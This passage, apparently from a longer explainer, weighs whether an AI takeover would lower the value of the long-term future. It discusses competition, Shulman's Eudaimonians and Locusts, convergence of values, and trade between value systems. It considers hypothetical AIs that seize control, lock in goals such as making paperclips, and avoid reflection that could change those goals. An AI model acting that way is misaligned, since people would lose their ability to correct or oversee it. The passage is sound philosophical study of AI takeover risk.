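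Assadi thinks something similar could happen again. Digital minds that could copy and modify themselves might evolve quickly, with the best workers multiplying fastest. Just as whales lost the feet they no longer needed, digital minds might lose anything that didn't help them compete. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they even lose conscious experience. Bostrom had discussed such evolution in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) describes the same process in space, where settlers who use resources for anything except producing more settlers gradually lose out to those who don't.

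If such a contest continued to its end, the descendants of kind humans and of paperclip-making machines might both do nothing but spread, and H − A would then be close to zero.

Assadi describes three things that could prevent this. A world government could ban profitable practices that nobody wants. Independent groups could restrain themselves by agreement, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did in the 1970s, when they drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that a group could safely ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them.

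If an evolutionary future is unavoidable without at least one of these, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong agreement, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

With invented values of 60%, 50% and 40%, the minimum is 12%. Assadi, who doesn't recommend particular numbers, wants to show that anyone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident that at least one of the three safeguards will exist.

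Competition would make takeover irrelevant, though, only if both futures were evolutionary. If each has exactly a 12% chance of being evolutionary, the chance that both are is at most 12%, and about 1.4% if the two are independent. They probably aren't independent, because how easily settlers can defend a star depends partly on physics, which is the same in both futures. But a takeover by a single AI would create something very like a world government, so the AI future might escape competition even if the human-guided future did not.

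AI systems might also cooperate with each other better than people do. Some futurists expect them to show each other their code and bind themselves to keep promises. Assadi isn't convinced, because a neural network may understand its own workings no better than we understand our brains. He also mentions a 2015 programming contest where entrants wrote deceptive software for checking nuclear warheads. The winning program was meant to look sound to experts, but would have accepted an object containing very little nuclear material as a genuine warhead.

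Bostrom thinks it is "more likely true than not" that Earth-based life will eventually form a single decision-making agency at the highest level (quoted in Reducing Suffering's *The Future of Darwinism*). If that agency could lock in its goals, competition would end. Assadi points out that a world government would have to last, because one that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time available.

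### Whether good values slow settlers down

Even without a government, good values might survive if they put their holders at very little disadvantage. The earliest version of this argument that Assadi knows of comes from Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start to settle an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as they can. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can spread almost as fast if they put off creating happy lives until they have reached the most distant galaxies.

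To estimate the delay, Shulman starts with the data a self-copying probe has to carry: an AI that can navigate and build factories, star maps, and a vast technical library. This might take up many exabytes. Instructions to create happy lives at the end of the journey might add one part in a billion, and the probe could carry even simpler instructions to obey orders that arrive later. Since the data may be only a small part of the probe's mass, Shulman suggests that the extra instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or about four days at close to the speed of light. Meteorites and uneven gaps between stars would matter far more than this delay.

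This works only because there is a limit to how far anyone can go. The universe is expanding, and galaxies more than some billions of light years away are already out of reach. Over a trillion trillion light years, the same tiny handicap would leave the Eudaimonians a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts would surround them. Shulman also thinks error-correcting codes would keep the instructions intact on the way, so natural selection would have few mutations to act on.

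Carlsmith was less confident in a July 2025 talk. He discussed an assumption, named by Christiano, that agents with good values can always "steal the strategies" of their rivals. The Locusts might violate this assumption by doing things that nobody else would want to copy. For example, they might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy, even for paperclips, would find this absurd. Two civilisations with uses for the galaxy could agree not to burn it, but the Locusts wouldn't agree, because they like burning things.

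A 1% handicap matters far more than a handicap of one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, it means arriving about 100 million years late, and luck with meteorites could not make up for that. Shulman answered that the Eudaimonians would burn resources too, for as long as doing so increased the total they could eventually use. As unclaimed galaxies ran out, burning would gain them less and less, and they would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached. Hanson agreed that this could work but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

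Shulman's answer is convincing if burning is worthwhile only near the frontier and settlers can defend what they have claimed. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, and so expected unrestrained Locusts to destroy roughly 20% of the value. Carlsmith said people often tell him they are confident about space warfare, which surprises him.

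If Shulman is right, patience also helps agents with bad or pointless values. An AI that wanted paperclips could spread at full speed and start making them once there were no more galaxies to claim. A civilisation's initial values would then determine how it used those galaxies, so competition would not make takeover matter any less.

For competition to erase the difference completely, the same kind of agent would have to win in both futures, and win before anybody had made much use of the stars. There may not be a single kind of winner. As Carlsmith puts it, a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, so two civilisations with different beginnings might settle into different stable arrangements. Small exceptions to competition would also leave a large difference in absolute terms. Suppose the best achievable future is worth 10²³ good lives, and one star system in a thousand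 is safe from competitors. If people would have used those systems well and an AI would have wasted them, the remaining difference would be worth 10²⁰ lives.

A world won by Locusts might not be worthless either. Carlsmith notes that Locusts would have to be extremely intelligent to build spaceships and outwit each other, and that any mind able to model itself might be conscious. He still thinks unrestrained competition could be very bad, and that the best futures would require a good deal of control over it. But he also worries that a power strong enough to stop anyone from becoming a Locust could become a tyranny.

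### Whether reflection leads to the same values

Humans and AI systems might also come to agree. The usual reason to doubt this is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. On this view, a superintelligent AI could aim only to make paperclips without making a mistake that further thought would correct.

Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can argue against the thesis like this:

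1. A sufficiently intelligent mind could discover moral truths, much as it could discover the laws of physics.
2. Anyone who sincerely believes that something is good is motivated to pursue it.
3. So a sufficiently intelligent mind would end up pursuing what is good, whatever it wanted at first.

If this argument works, an AI that took over would eventually do what wise humans would have done. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, says that a surprising number of readers of earlier drafts believed something similar about human dictators. They thought that a dictator, under the right conditions, would work out what makes the future valuable and mostly achieve it.

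Moorhouse and MacAskill think agreement is more likely if moral realism is true, but they don't expect that to be enough. Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs necessarily motivate the people who hold them. If they don't, an AI could know everything about ethics and have no motivation to act on it, just as many people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't. If they do, people may avoid acquiring beliefs that would make them act against their own interests, and an AI could do the same. For example, an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would have a strong reason not to study philosophy if it suspected that doing so would change its goal.

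But the orthogonality thesis is about possible minds, not the ones developers are likely to build. So refuting the realist's argument shows only that intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, not that an AI's values would be bad.

Even if there are no moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, people might agree once they had corrected their factual errors and reflected carefully. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt this. Like Carlsmith, they think even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best. The two would also have to agree on what sort of brain or computer produces those experiences most efficiently. People might also disagree about how to reflect, such as how far to trust their first intuitions, and no fact would settle who was right.

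People today agree that many things are good, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is partly because health and wealth help with almost any aim. The agreement could end once everybody has as much of both as they want. They compare people who have done little moral reflection to walkers who have gone ten metres from the same spot. Two walkers whose paths differ by one degree are 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. Moral views that are close now could likewise move far apart with more reflection.

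Moral progress is another reason for optimism, since slavery is now illegal everywhere and far more people accept democracy than did two centuries ago, but it isn't clear what drove these changes. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that liberal values may have spread because liberal countries happened to win wars, because such values suited industrial economies, or because countries that trade have reasons to conform. None of these explanations gives us much reason to expect progress to continue after AI has transformed the economy. Some groups also won better treatment by protesting and going on strike, but chickens can't do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

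Superintelligent advisers would help people correct mistakes. Each person might run billions of simulations of themselves reflecting for millions of years. But people would have to want the results, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think most would find a much more reflective version of themselves confusing or alien. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. People might choose their AI advisers the same way.

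Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish convergence among very different minds, including aliens and AIs, from convergence that requires a similar starting point. The second kind would make takeover a greater loss, because it would improve the human-guided future without improving the AI-guided one. The values below are invented, with the best achievable future set at 100.

| Who reaches good values by reflecting | Human-guided future (H) | AI future (A) | Difference (H − A) |
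|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and AI systems | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Humans only | 90 | 5 | 85 |
| Neither | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Even in the top row, the difference disappears completely only if the AI reaches good values before it does anything irreversible. An AI that made paperclips for the first million years of a billion-year future would lose a thousandth of the future's total value, but one that locked in its goals on the first day might never change them.

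### Trade between value systems

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely way to reach a future with most of the achievable value is for a minority to have accurate moral views, want to act on them, and trade with everyone else. They mean a minority that could be as small as about one person in a million, weighted by power.

They compare this to a millionaire who wants every Roman coin that bears Julius Caesar's portrait. He can acquire most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because the other collectors would rather have his money. Moral views can differ in ways that allow similar trades. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a pleasant, familiar utopia, while a smaller group of total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies, both groups get nearly everything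 they want.

Greenblatt's altruists relied on a similar exchange when they bought computation from people who cared about status. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that, as people become richer, more resources should go to those whose wants are hardest to satisfy. But they point out that these people needn't be altruists. Someone might want to collect galaxies for their own sake, or to have more shrines to himself than a rival has. Today's billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth would earn in a year at a 5% return.

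Trade could make the human-guided future and the AI future more alike if both contained a few powerful agents with good values. The human-guided future is more likely to contain them. Even if only one in a million people alive today had good values, that would be 8,000 people, though few of them would have much power. A billion copies of one AI model might all have the same values, and if those values were wrong, there would be no minority with good values among the copies to trade with.

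Humans who survived a takeover could try to trade with the AI. This might work if the AI wanted only a little, such as safety and a few star systems, and would sell the rest cheaply. It wouldn't work with a paperclip maximiser, which would use every galaxy to make paperclips and would want money only to make more of them.

Some deals are possible only while people keep control. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one contributor suggests that people who think a great future must be recognisably human might find a compromise with people who hope for successors radically different from us. They could, for example, reserve one galaxy for humans and give others to carefully chosen AI successors. After a takeover, those who wanted a human future would have very little to bargain with.

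Trade can also go wrong, particularly through threats, which Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss. Someone who learned that the utilitarians hated suffering could threaten to create vast amounts of it unless they gave up their galaxies. A single AI with no rivals would face no such threats, so this is one way a human-guided future with many centres of power could turn out worse.

Trade would remove the difference entirely only if both civilisations had enough agents with good values, compatible wants and reliable protection against threats. If the human-guided civilisation alone met these conditions, trade would widen the difference.

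### A target that both futures might miss

The two futures could also be alike because both are disappointing. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that even a future of great abundance could contain moral catastrophes, and that the best futures are a narrow target. They compare the search for one to a voyage to a small, distant island. Whether humans or AIs are in control, they will probably fail to reach such a future if they don't know what it would look like.

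People can hit a narrow target if they aim for it. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in *Convergence and Compromise*, hardly any of the possible ways to shape metal produce something that flies, but aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survived, was less than 1% of what it might be. Some of the arguments about convergence and trade persuaded him to raise this to nearly 10%, and after studying them further he settled on 5% to 10%.

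An estimate this low limits how much a takeover could reduce the future's value. If the best achievable future is worth 100 and the human-guided future is worth 10, a takeover can't reduce the value by more than 10, unless the AI future would have negative value. People who assume that human control leads to something close to utopia are therefore likely to overstate the difference in value.

But two failures need not be equally bad. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), the series that includes both essays, discusses value as a product of several factors, much as Yudkowsky's argument implies. If the human-guided future scores 0.68 out of 1 on each of ten factors, it achieves about 2% of the best possible value. If the AI future scores 0.63 on each, it achieves about 1%, or half as much. The two civilisations would look similar in every respect, and someone who compared them with utopia might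 call them equally disastrous.

If the best achievable future is worth 10²³ lives, however, the gap between 2% and 1% is worth

(0.02 − 0.01) × 10²³ = 10²¹ lives

or about 125 billion times the present population. The takeover has also destroyed half of what humanity would have achieved. Whether this is a small difference depends on whether we compare it with utopia, with the human-guided future or with the number of people now alive.

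If both futures go badly, the difference between them disappears completely only if they are worth exactly the same. This could easily happen if both are worth nothing, as they would be if only conscious beings mattered and both civilisations consisted of machines that felt nothing. But if the two futures fail for unrelated reasons, they are very unlikely to lose the same amount of value.

Both futures could also miss the target and still contain very different amounts of suffering. A human-guided future worth 2 and an AI future worth −5 would both fall far short of 100, but they would differ by 7, more than three times the human-guided future's value. If people spread factory farming to other planets and an AI did not, the human-guided future might be the one with negative value.

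A low estimate of the human-guided future's value also affects what people should work on. Suppose there is a 10% chance of takeover, the human-guided future is worth 2, and the AI future is worth 1. The expected value is then 1.9. Removing the risk entirely would raise it to 2.0. Improving the human-guided future from 2 to 3 without changing the risk would raise it to 2.8, a gain nine times as large. On these numbers, someone who cared only about the long run should prefer to improve the human-guided future unless that was more than nine times as hard as removing the risk.
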